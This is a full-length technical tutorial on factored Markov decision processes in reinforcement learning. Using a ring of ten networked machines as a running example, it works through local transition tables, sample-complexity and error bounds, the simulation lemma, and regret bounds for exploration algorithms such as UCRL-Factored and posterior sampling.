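# Learning factored Markov decision processes with known and unknown structure

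## What a factored Markov decision process is

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a decision problem that involves many steps and chance. At each step, a decision maker sees the state of a system, chooses an action and receives a reward. The system then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. A factored MDP is an MDP whose state consists of several variables, where the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones. Many engineered systems have this structure. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a long production line, in which only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it over a single time step.

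A system like that takes far fewer numbers to describe, so a learner has far fewer numbers to estimate. Since the late 1990s, researchers have been working out how much data this saves when the learner knows which variables affect which. Somewhat later, they took up the harder question of whether a learner can also discover those dependencies from the data.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

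*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition function P(s' | s, a), which gives the probability that the system moves from s to s' under a. "Markov" refers to the assumption in P that, given the current state, earlier history does not help predict the next state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) points out that this is a property of the model, not of the system itself. If the next state depends on the last k states, the assumption can be restored by combining those k states into a single larger state.

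A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state s is the total reward the decision maker can expect by starting there and following the rule:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value from every state. Some authors instead sum rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or use the long-run average reward. This choice changes the exact form of theorems but not the meaning of "factored". Computing a good policy from a known P and R is called planning. In a learning problem, the decision maker does not know P and has only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.

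### A ring of ten machines

Take ten computers connected in a ring, each either up or down. At every step an administrator reboots one machine or none, which makes 11 possible actions, and earns one unit of reward for each machine that is up. A machine's next state depends on its own current state and on that of its left neighbour. This is a version of the "SysAdmin" problem that Guestrin and colleagues used as their running example. Guestrin (2003), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments*, gives these probabilities for a one-way ring of four machines, and they serve equally well for ten:

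| Left neighbour now | Machine now | Chance of being up next, if rebooted | Chance of being up next, otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down | down | 1 | 0.05 |
| down | up | 1 | 0.5 |
| up | down | 1 | 0.09 |
| up | up | 1 | 0.9 |

A working machine fails one time in ten if its neighbour is working and one time in two if its neighbour is down. A machine that is down usually stays down until someone reboots it.

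Ten two-valued variables make 2^10 = 1,024 states. A "flat" model treats these states as 1,024 unrelated labels. Its transition table needs a row for every pair of state and action, which makes 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 rows. Each row holds 1,024 probabilities that sum to one, so 1,023 of them are free. The full table therefore has 1,024 × 11 × 1,023 = 11,523,072 free numbers. For a ring of twenty machines, the same calculation gives about 23 trillion.

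### The product formula

Now write the state as a list of d state variables, s = (s_1, ..., s_d), each with at most W possible values. For each variable i, let pa(i) be its parents: the current variables on which its next value depends. The transition function is factored if

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} P_i\left(s'_i \mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, a\right)$$

where s_pa(i) means the current values of the parents of i. Each P_i is a local transition table. It has one row for each context, meaning one assignment of values to the parents together with the action. Let m be the largest number of parents any variable has, and L the largest number of contexts. In the ring d = 10, W = 2 and m = 2, since a machine counts among its own parents. Two parents with two values each, times 11 actions, give L = 44.

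Suppose machine 3 is down, the other nine are up, and the administrator reboots machine 3. Machine 3 comes up with probability 1. Machine 4's left neighbour is down, so machine 4 stays up with probability 0.5. Each of the remaining eight stays up with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten are up at the next step is therefore 1 × 0.5 × 0.9^8, or about 0.215. If the administrator does nothing, machine 3 comes up with probability 0.09 instead of 1, and the chance falls to about 0.019. Any of the 11.5 million entries in the full table can be calculated this way, by looking up ten probabilities and multiplying them.

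The local tables hold one free number per context, because the chance of being down is one minus the chance of being up. That makes 10 machines × 4 parent assignments × 11 actions = 440 free numbers. In general the count is at most d × L × (W − 1).

Multiplying the local probabilities is valid only if the next values of the variables are independent of one another, given the current state and the action. In the ring, once the current state and action are fixed, learning that machine 3 has just failed must not change the probability that machine 4 failed in the same step. A power cut that takes out both at once would violate this assumption, and such same-step dependence needs a richer model. The independence lasts for only one step, because a failure of machine 3 makes a failure of machine 4 more likely one step later, and then machine 5. Over many steps, as Guestrin notes, all the variables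 usually become correlated.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which uses the same form for the transition function, warns that exact factorisation rarely holds in practice. The formula is best seen as an idealisation that some systems come close to.

The saving comes from both the independence assumption and the short lists of parents. Even if every machine in the ring depended on all ten, the independence assumption would reduce the local tables to 10 × 1,024 × 11 = 112,640 numbers, about a hundred times fewer than the full table. Cutting each machine's parents from ten to two divides that by a further 256. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks give the general version for n two-valued variables and a single action. An explicit transition matrix has 2^(2n) entries, and a product in which every variable depends on all n needs on the order of n × 2^n. A product with at most k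 parents per variable needs no more than n × 2^k, and is the only one of the three that stays manageable as n grows.

Their own example is an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Six variables describe it, two with five values and four with two, which makes 400 states. The matrix for the single action of moving counterclockwise has 160,000 entries, against 66 in the factored version. That case is extreme, because under this action the six variables do not interact at all. When they let the robot deliver coffee whenever it is in the office with some, more variables depend on one another and the figure rises to 118. (These counts include the entries that follow from probabilities summing to one. Without them the first comparison is 159,600 against 48.)

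The ring requires 440 numbers only if the learner knows the parents but treats the 11 actions as unrelated. In Guestrin's table, an action affects a machine only through whether it reboots that machine. A learner that knew this would need 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 numbers, and one that also knew the machines were identical would need 8. Such regularities are common. In the robot example, the variable for an unfulfilled coffee request has 20 contexts under the "deliver coffee" action but only three distinct patterns of behaviour, so a small decision tree can replace the table.

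Osband and Van Roy obtain part of this saving by also splitting the action into components and treating them as possible parents. Under their convention, a variable with m parents has about W^m contexts, with no separate factor for the number of actions. Because of this difference, bounds from different papers can look the same in m but differ by a factor of 11.

### The network drawing, and where the idea came from

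A factored MDP is usually drawn as a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network has a node for each random variable, arrows showing direct probabilistic dependence, and a table for each node giving the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The dynamic version has two columns of nodes, one for the current state variables and one for the same variables a step later, with arrows running from the first column to the second. For the ring, the network has 20 nodes and 20 arrows, with each machine's next state receiving one arrow from its own current state and one from its left neighbour's.

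The missing arrows carry most of the information. With no arrow from machine 7 to machine 3, the current status of machine 7 doesn't help predict machine 3 one step ahead if we already know the status of machines 2 and 3. Guestrin and colleagues represent actions by using a separate network for each one, and the networks can differ. Under "reboot machine 3", for instance, machine 3 is certain to come up, so its next state doesn't depend on any machine's current state.

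The networks go back to Dean and Kanazawa (1989), who in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* wanted to combine knowledge of cause and effect with knowledge of how facts tend to persist. Guestrin and colleagues credit *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 1995) with first using such a network to represent a large MDP. That paper presented an algorithm for building optimal policies without listing every state, and the same three researchers developed the approach in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000). All this early work took the network as given and focused on planning with it. Planning can take exponentially long in the worst case, even when the description is short.

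The definition has changed little since. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Briglia, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product over two time slices but allows neural networks in place of the local tables. Variables can then take continuous values, and a node with many parents does not need an enormous table.

Rewards usually factor too, as a sum instead of a product. The total reward is R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_l, where each term depends on a small set of variables and perhaps on the action. In the ring there are ten terms, one per machine, each worth 1 if that machine is up and 0 otherwise. Osband and Van Roy also assume that the learner observes every term separately. An administrator could tell from a total of 7 that seven machines were up, but not which ones.

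### Four levels of ignorance

"Learning a factored MDP" can mean several quite different problems, depending on what the learner knows at the outset.

In the simplest case, only the probabilities are unknown. The learner is given the parents of every variable and must estimate the entries in the local tables, which means estimating 440 numbers in the ring. Osband and Van Roy study this setting, and it remains common. *Neural Bayesian Networks* assumes a given graph and leaves structure learning to future work, and *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) assumes that the factored state space is known and only the local transition distributions are unknown.

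In the next harder case, the learner knows the variables but not their parents, and knows that no variable has more than m parents. Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) make this assumption in *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure*. In the ring, with m = 2, each machine has 45 candidate pairs of parents, so the ten machines together have about 34 quadrillion possible structures. But the product formula lets the learner consider each machine separately, which leaves only 10 × 45 = 450 candidates to check. Rosenberg and Mansour note that their method can also use partial knowledge of the structure, such as the parents of some variables but not others.

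Without the bound m, any subset of the ten machines could be the parents of any one of them, so each machine has 1,024 candidate parent sets. The learner would also have no assurance that the system is simple enough for the factored form to help, since a machine with ten parents would have 11,264 contexts, as many as the flat table has rows. Rosenberg and Mansour's main results assume that the learner knows m, and their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with m.

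The last possibility is that the variables themselves are unknown. The administrator might see a camera image of the server room, or a code between 1 and 1,024 with no hint of how it relates to the machines. The ring is as sparse as before, but the learner cannot write down the product formula until it has found quantities to use in place of s_1 to s_10.

### How to measure the cost of learning

The theory mainly uses two measures. One is sample complexity, the number of transitions N(ε, δ) that a learner needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. With δ = 0.05, the learner may fail one time in twenty. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, counts episodes of H steps instead of transitions. The paper reports that a learner in a flat MDP with S states and A actions needs on the order of S × A × H³/ε² episodes,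 up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better across all such MDPs.

That rate grows with S × A, the number of rows in the flat table, not with the number of entries. The ratio of 11.5 million to 440 therefore overstates how much a learner in the ring could save. Comparing the 11,264 rows with each machine's 44 contexts gives a more realistic but still rough estimate of the gap.

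Regret is the reward lost over T steps of learning, relative to an optimal policy. Rosenberg and Mansour define it as T times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward the learner collected. Regret grows in proportion to T if the learner never improves, while growth like √T means that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Osband and Van Roy cite a lower bound showing that any algorithm meant for all MDPs must have regret of order √(SAT) on some of them. Such an algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of S × A steps before it can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. For an MDP the size of a thirty-machine ring, that is about 33 billion steps, which is a reason to use structure.

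The right measure depends on the application. Steier argues that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable, while a treatment policy learned from hospital records needs a guarantee before anyone deploys it. The two measures are related, because an algorithm that limits the number of bad episodes at every accuracy level ε simultaneously also has a bound on its regret.

Either way, much depends on how the learner gets its data. The most convenient source is a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. In the ring, four starting states are enough to put every machine in all four of its parent assignments: all up, all down, and the two patterns in which up and down alternate. Trying each of these with all 11 actions takes 44 queries and samples each of the 440 contexts once, whereas sampling every row of the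 flat table once would take 11,264 queries. One sample per context is far too few to estimate a probability. A learner without a simulator must reach the states it wants to learn from through its own actions, or rely on whatever states a fixed data set contains.

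## Estimating the transition probabilities when the parents are known

A learner that knows the parents can fill in the local transition tables by counting. For variable i and context c, let N_i(c) be the number of recorded transitions in which the variable started in that context, and let N_i(c, v) be the number of those after which it had the value v. The estimate is the second count divided by the first:

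$$\hat P_i(v \mid c) = \frac{N_i(c, v)}{N_i(c)}$$

Suppose the ring's log contains 200 steps on which machine 4 was up, its left neighbour was down and the administrator rebooted machine 3. If machine 4 was still up after 104 of them, the estimated probability that it stays up is 0.52, while the true value is 0.5. Multiplying ten such fractions gives the estimated probability P̂(s' | s, a) of any next state.

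Tian, Qian and Sra (2020) use this estimator in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*. They note that a learner could instead count how often each complete state follows each state and action, but that this would ignore the factored structure.

The formula would divide by zero for a context with no visits, and authors handle this differently. Tian and colleagues replace the zero in the denominator with 1, which leaves a row of zeros. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, assume that both values of a two-valued variable are equally likely. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* takes the most cautious approach, in which the learner treats every distribution as possible until it has data.

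### One transition updates every table

Suppose machine 3 is down, the other nine are up, and the administrator reboots machine 3. This step is a visit to the context "left neighbour up, itself down" for machine 3, "left neighbour down, itself up" for machine 4, and "both up" for the other eight machines. The next state provides one outcome for each of the ten tables. In a flat model, the same step would add one observation to one of 11,264 rows.

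This also lets the learner make predictions about states it has never seen. Trying all 11 actions in the four starting states described earlier gives it data for all 440 contexts. It can then look up ten probabilities for any of the other 1,020 states and multiply them. A flat learner would have no data for any of those states.

The extrapolation is only as accurate as the product formula. If failures in the same step are dependent, for example because of power cuts, each machine's own failure rate can still be estimated correctly, but the product will misestimate how often machines fail together, even with more data.

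### Adding up the local errors

Each local estimate is slightly wrong, and the learner needs to know how large the error in the product of ten of them can be. This is usually measured by the L1 error, the sum over all next states of the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 2. For a two-valued variable, it is twice the absolute error in the probability of being up.

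The L1 error of the product is at most the sum of the local L1 errors. To prove this, fix a state and an action, and write P_i and P̂_i for the true and estimated distributions of variable i's next value. Start from the true product and swap in the estimates one factor at a time. After k swaps the product is

$$Q_k = \hat P_1 \cdots \hat P_k \, P_{k+1} \cdots P_d$$

so Q_0 is the true distribution and Q_d is the estimated one. Q_k and Q_{k−1} differ only in factor k, and therefore

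$$\|Q_k - Q_{k-1}\|_1 = \sum_{s'} \Big(\prod_{j<k} \hat P_j(s'_j)\Big) \left|\hat P_k(s'_k) - P_k(s'_k)\right| \Big(\prod_{j>k} P_j(s'_j)\Big) = \|\hat P_k - P_k\|_1$$

The last step works because the factors on either side are probability distributions, which sum to one. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Q_0 to Q_d is at most the sum of the d individual steps:

$$\|\hat P - P\|_1 \le \sum_{i=1}^{d} \|\hat P_i - P_i\|_1$$

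Osband and Van Roy call this the key result that lets them build a confidence set around each local table rather than around the whole transition function. It also means that a learner can aim for a local error of ε/d to get a total error of ε.

That is often stricter than necessary. Suppose ten independent variables each have a true up-probability of 0.5 and the learner estimates 0.505 for all of them. The local L1 errors add up to 0.1, but the L1 error of the product is only about 0.025. The sum can also be close to the true error. If each of ten machines fails with probability 0.005 and the learner, having seen no failures, estimates zero, the local errors again add up to 0.1 and the true error is 0.098.

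A different measure of error deals with both cases. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the estimate from the truth is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s') \ln \frac{\hat P(s')}{P(s')}$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so for factored distributions the divergence splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{KL}(\hat P_i \,\|\, P_i)$$

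Pinsker's inequality converts this back to L1 error, which is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. The total L1 error is therefore at most ε if the total divergence is at most ε²/2, or ε²/(2d) for each of the d variables. Away from probabilities of 0 and 1, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the L1 error, so a divergence of ε²/(2d) corresponds to a local L1 error on the order of ε/√d. Adding the local L1 errors directly would require each to be at most ε/d.

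The KL requirement is stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. In the ring, with ε = 0.1, each variable may have a divergence of up to 0.0005. That allows an error of about 0.016 in an up-probability of 0.5, but only about 0.007 in one of 0.05. Meeting the stricter requirement does not require more data, because the observed frequency of a rare event also varies less from sample to sample.

### How many visits the ring needs

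For a total L1 error of 0.1 by simple addition, each of the ten machines may contribute 0.01, so every up-probability must be within 0.005 of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of n independent observations can stray from its expected value. For an estimated probability p̂ it gives

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

The learner needs all 440 estimates to be good at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Setting 440 × 2e^(−2nt²) equal to 0.05 with t = 0.005 gives

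$$n = \frac{\ln(880/0.05)}{2 \times 0.005^2} \approx 195{,}500$$

visits to every context.

The KL calculation uses the same union bound with a different inequality. For a two-valued variable, the Chernoff bound puts the probability that KL(p̂ ‖ p) reaches x at no more than 2e^(−nx). With x = 0.0005, the answer is n = ln(17,600)/0.0005, or about 19,550 visits. The saving is exactly a factor of ten, the number of machines. In general, for two-valued variables, the two counts are

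$$n_{\text{L1}} = \frac{2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2dL}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{KL}} = \frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2dL}{\delta}$$

The number of contexts appears only inside the logarithm, so requiring hundreds of estimates to succeed together raises the counts only slightly. The number of variables matters much more. For a ring of twenty machines, the first count rises to about 889,000 and the second to about 44,500.

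Even 19,550 visits per context is more than the ring needs, because that figure comes from making each machine's divergence small separately, when only their sum matters. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) bounds the whole distribution of the divergence after n samples, not just its tail. If a simulator supplies a fixed number of samples per context, the ten machines' estimates are independent, so their bounds combine into a bound on the sum. With a union bound over all 11,264 state-action pairs, the requirement then falls to about 7,000 visits per context.

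With the simulator, 44 queries visit every context once. (Finding queries that serve many variables together takes more thought in an irregular network, and Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, treat it as a graph-colouring problem.) The totals are as follows:

| Method | Visits per context or row | Total simulator queries |
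| --- | --- | --- |
| Factored, adding L1 errors | 195,500 | 8.6 million |
| Factored, KL divergence limited for each machine | 19,550 | 860,000 |
| Factored, KL divergence limited for the sum | 7,000 | 310,000 |
| Flat table | 144,400 | 1.6 billion |

The flat figure comes from the standard L1 bound for a distribution with many outcomes, which Osband and Van Roy also use for their local tables. Each flat row needs fewer samples than a context does under simple addition, but there are 11,264 rows, and each query helps with only one of them.

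The number of samples needed probably can't grow more slowly than in proportion to d. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that a whole Bayesian network with known parents can be learned by counting, from a number of samples that grows linearly in the number of variables, up to a logarithmic factor. They also cite a lower bound of order d/ε² for the easier task of telling whether two unknown networks on the same graph are identical or at least ε apart.

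The method for combining errors also affects how much data a learner needs in practice. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker compared how many trajectories different learners needed to guarantee a given level of performance with 99.99% confidence. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, a flat learner needed a million, and a factored learner that added L1 errors needed 300,000. Keeping an interval for each local probability and multiplying the endpoints reduced this to 100,000, and a tighter description of the possible products of the same intervals reduced it to 60,000.

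### From transition error to value error

A total L1 error of 0.1 sounds small. Whether it is small enough depends on how far ahead the decision maker looks, because a model that is slightly wrong at every step drifts away from the real system. The simulation lemma bounds the damage. Assume that rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and that the L1 error is at most ε for every state and action. Then, for any policy π and any starting state,

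$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where V̂ is the policy's value in the estimated model.

The proof splits the value error into a mistake made now and mistakes made later:

$$V_\pi - \hat V_\pi = \gamma\,(P - \hat P)V_\pi + \gamma\,\hat P\,(V_\pi - \hat V_\pi)$$

Here P and P̂ average over the next state. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range from V does not change the first term, because both distributions sum to one, and it leaves values of at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in absolute value. The first term is therefore at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second is at most γ times the largest value error. Solving for that error gives the lemma.

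One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the size of the values, and the other reflects the number of steps over which errors accumulate. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the corresponding bound of εH(H − 1)/4 for a fixed horizon of H steps without discounting.

They also show that the lemma is loose when γ is close to 1. The recursive proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. By tracking how much the two distributions still overlap, Lobel and Parr obtain

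$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

and construct an example that reaches this bound exactly. For ε = 0.1, the two bounds are as follows, in percent of the highest possible value:

| Discount factor | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 495% | 83% |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) credits Lobel and Parr with showing that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is tight. This is true only in the limit of small errors, where the older formula is the best linear approximation to Lobel and Parr's. At γ = 0.99, the older formula gives an error nearly five times larger than the largest possible error.

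So for a decision maker who looks ten or more steps ahead, a total error of 0.1 gives only a weak guarantee. Reducing the value error to 1% at γ = 0.9 requires an ε of about 0.0022. Since the number of visits grows with 1/ε², every count above would increase by a factor of about 2,000. If the learner plans in the estimated model and uses the resulting policy in the real system, the bound on its loss is twice the value error, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. Keeping that loss under 1% would multiply the counts by another four.

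These are worst-case figures, and the ring is far from the worst case. In Lobel and Parr's example, the true system gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model has a small chance at each step of entering a state with no reward and no exit. In the ring, a wrongly predicted failure does limited harm because the administrator can reboot the machine. Osband and Van Roy take account of this by replacing the full range of values with the gap between the best and worst states under the optimal policy.

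Tian and colleagues go further by using the fact that a planner only needs an accurate average of the optimal value function over next states, which is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. They point out that the error of this average can't be bounded by simply adding up a bound for each variable, because the inequality this needs fails even with only two variables, each with two values. They therefore add an extra term for each pair of variables, and these terms shrink quickly as data accumulate. The gain grows with the number of values per variable, so two-valued machines would benefit little.

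### Rare contexts

All of these counts are visits per context, and only a simulator lets the learner sample any context it chooses. Suppose the data come from an administrator who keeps the machines running. From a state with all ten machines up, machines 6 and 7 go down together one time in a hundred. Even if the administrator then picked among the 11 actions at random, the context "machines 6 and 7 both down, reboot machine 3" would occur only about once in 1,100 steps, so 19,550 visits would take more than 21 million steps. A sensible administrator would reboot machine 6 or 7 instead, so collecting the visits would take even longer.

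It is tempting to reply that a context this rare hardly matters. For predicting more data from the same source, that's correct. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that the KL error of a Bayesian network is the sum of its local KL errors, each weighted by how often its context occurs. They call a context "light" if its probability is below the target error divided by the number of contexts. All the light contexts together then add at most the target error, even when the learner fills them with a uniform guess. (They measure the divergence in the other direction, of the truth from the estimate, which becomes infinite if the learner assigns zero probability to something possible. In contexts with enough data, they avoid this by adding one imaginary observation of each value.)

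A new policy, however, produces its own distribution of contexts. The simulation lemma therefore assumes an error below ε in every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that measures model error under the policy that collected the data, so it needs an extra term for how far the evaluated policy differs from that one. A planner working from the administrator's log might favour letting several machines fail before rebooting any, because the log contains too few such episodes for an accurate estimate of the harm.

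Some theoretical work avoids the problem by assumption. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016), which concerns checking a network against a reference, calls a network "balanced" if, among other things, every assignment of values to a variable's parents has at least some minimum probability. Such an assumption may be unavoidable with a fixed data set. Steier notes that poor coverage can make a guarantee vacuous however simple the structure is. A learner that controls the reboots can instead leave neighbouring machines down on purpose for a while, giving up some reward to collect the data.

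## Exploring when the parents are known: sample and regret bounds

An exploration algorithm must determine when data are worth the reward lost in collecting them. The algorithms below are all given the parents and estimate the local tables by counting, so they differ mainly in how they treat rarely visited contexts.

### Known and unknown contexts

Kearns and Koller's DBN-E³ (1999) extended E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), a method for flat MDPs, to MDPs described by a dynamic Bayesian network. Factored Rmax, which Guestrin, Patrascu and Schuurmans studied in 2002 and Strehl in 2007, is a simpler related algorithm. In both, a context counts as unknown until the learner has visited it n times, where n is large enough to make the context's row in the local table accurate.

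Factored Rmax plans in a deliberately optimistic model. Variables in known contexts follow their estimated probabilities. If a state and action put even one variable in an unknown context, the model gives the highest possible reward from then on. DBN-E³ instead computes separate policies for earning reward among the known contexts and for reaching unknown ones, and then chooses between them.

Suppose the administrator has rarely rebooted machine 3 while machines 6 and 7 were both down. In the optimistic model, a policy that lets 6 and 7 fail and then reboots machine 3 appears to earn the maximum reward forever. The administrator follows it, earns less than the model predicted, and records a visit to this context. After n visits the context is known, and the model no longer assumes that it leads to the maximum reward.

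This gives a guarantee that the learner either earns or learns. Consider a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the policy meets an unknown context during the run. Until that happens, the optimistic model and the real system behave almost identically. Apart from estimation error, the model's value is at least the true optimum, so the policy's real value falls short of the optimum by at most about pH. If p is below ε/H, the administrator is already earning within ε of the optimum. If p is larger, each run has a chance of more than ε/H of adding a visit to an unknown context. Such visits eventually run out, because the local tables have at most dL contexts between them and each can absorb only n visits. The expected number of poor runs is therefore at most about

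$$dL \times n \times \frac{H}{\varepsilon}$$

The same argument applies to a flat learner, but the count must include all S × A rows of its table. The ring has 11,264 rows compared with 440 contexts, and a ring of thirty machines has 33 billion rows compared with 3,720 contexts.

The required n also differs. With the earlier figures for a total L1 error of 0.1, the factored learner needs up to 8.6 million visits in all (19,550 for each context) and the flat learner 1.6 billion. The factored learner needs ten times as many visits as it would with a simulator, because in the worst case unknown contexts turn up one machine at a time.

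The weakness of this approach is its dependence on ε. Since n grows like 1/ε², the number of poor runs grows like 1/ε³. The learner also has to fix ε in advance and may lose up to ε per run indefinitely. With the best choice of ε for a given T, the argument above gives regret of order T^(3/4), which is worse than √T. Osband and Van Roy similarly criticize the early guarantees for containing several high-order terms, although they were polynomial. Xu and Tewari (2020) note a further restriction of DBN-E³ in *Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, which is that its analysis relies on the mixing time, a measure of how quickly the system's state stops depending on where it started.

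### Optimism and posterior sampling

Osband and Van Roy's two algorithms from 2014 have no sharp line between known and unknown. Both work in episodes of H steps and keep one policy for a whole episode. The first, UCRL-Factored, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the local tables from the counts so far.
2. Around each estimated row, mark out the distributions that are still plausible. These are all the distributions within an L1 distance of √(β/N), where N is the number of visits to the context and, in episode k, β = 4W ln(4dLk/δ).
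3. Consider every factored MDP that has the given parents and whose rows are all plausible. Find the one whose best policy earns the most.
4. Follow that policy for one episode and add the new transitions to the counts.

In the ring, with δ = 0.05, if a context has 1,000 visits at the start of episode 100, the plausible distributions lie within an L1 distance of about 0.35 of the observed frequencies. The probability of being up can therefore differ from its observed frequency by about 0.17 in either direction. If a machine has stayed up half the time in that context, the learner may plan as though the probability were 0.67. With 100,000 visits, it could shift the probability by less than 0.02.

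The second algorithm, posterior sampling (PSRL), explores through random sampling instead of optimism. It starts from a prior distribution over factored MDPs with the given parents. Before each episode, it updates this distribution on the data, draws one MDP at random, and follows the optimal policy for that MDP. For the ring, this can mean one random draw for each of the 440 contexts. If a machine stayed up on 104 of 200 visits to some context and the prior was uniform, the drawn probability of staying up will usually lie between 0.45 and 0.59. In a context without any data, it could be anything from 0 to 1, and will occasionally be high enough to make the context worth visiting.

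### The counting argument

Why does the regret of these algorithms grow only like √T? Take one episode, and let the "imagined" MDP be the one that the learner chose or drew. The regret is the optimal value in the real system minus the value that the learner's policy earns there. Adding and subtracting the policy's value in the imagined MDP splits this into two differences:

$$\big(V^{\text{real}}_{\text{best}} - V^{\text{imagined}}_{\text{chosen}}\big) + \big(V^{\text{imagined}}_{\text{chosen}} - V^{\text{real}}_{\text{chosen}}\big)$$

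The first difference is at most zero for UCRL-Factored, up to planning error, whenever the real MDP is among the plausible ones. It is zero on average for posterior sampling, because the real MDP and the sampled one have the same distribution given the data.

The second difference measures how wrong the imagined MDP is about the policy that the learner actually follows. Only states and actions that occur during the episode contribute to it. Let Ψ be the span, meaning the largest difference in value between any two states under the imagined MDP's optimal policy. Apart from errors in the rewards and random fluctuations that average out, a step costs at most half of Ψ times the L1 error of the transition probabilities. That error is at most the sum of the local errors. Two plausible rows can be at most 2√(β/N) apart, so the cost of step t is at most

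$$\Psi \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{N_i(c_{i,t})}}$$

where c_{i,t} is the context of variable i at that step.

It remains to add this up over T steps. The first visit to a context contributes 1, the second 1/√2, the third 1/√3, and so on, and N such terms add up to at most 2√N. A variable is in exactly one context at every step, so the visits to its L contexts add up to T. The sum of their square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives

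$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i(c_{i,t})}} \le 2\sum_{c} \sqrt{N_i(c)} \le 2\sqrt{LT}$$

(The learner updates its counts only between episodes. This adds a term that depends on H and L but does not grow with T.) Since β is proportional to the number of values, up to a logarithm, the regret is of order

$$\text{connectedness} \times \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sqrt{\text{contexts}_i \times \text{values}_i \times T}$$

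"Connectedness" is the expected span for posterior sampling and the diameter D for UCRL-Factored. D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under the best policy for that pair. Osband and Van Roy point out that the span can be exponentially smaller than D. However, their bound for UCRL-Factored holds with high probability for every MDP with the given parents, while their bound for posterior sampling holds on average over the prior.

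On the ring the sum is 10 × √(44 × 2) × √T, or about 94√T. A flat MDP is the special case of a single variable with 1,024 values and 11,264 contexts, so the same formula gives 1,024 × √11 × √T, or about 3,400√T. The flat bound is about 36 times as large. Because the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T, the structured learner can guarantee any given average loss in about 1/1,300 as many steps.

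The bounds are numerically very weak. No action in any state has a probability above 0.041 of leading to the state in which the ten machines alternate between up and down, so the ring's diameter is at least 24. With that diameter, the constants in Osband and Van Roy's theorem, 100-step episodes, δ = 0.05 and rewards scaled to at most 1 per step, the bound exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, until about 40 billion steps have passed. The diameter is also a poor measure for this problem, since no administrator wants to reach the alternating state.

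### Better bounds for episodes of fixed length

Two later papers reduced the factors in front of √T for episodic problems. Tian and colleagues used the averaging argument described earlier to remove the number of values from under the square root. Their algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of each state and action, and the bonus shrinks as visit counts rise. F-UCBVI sets the bonus from the largest value an episode could have. F-EULER instead uses the estimated variance of the next state's value, which reduces a factor of H to √H.

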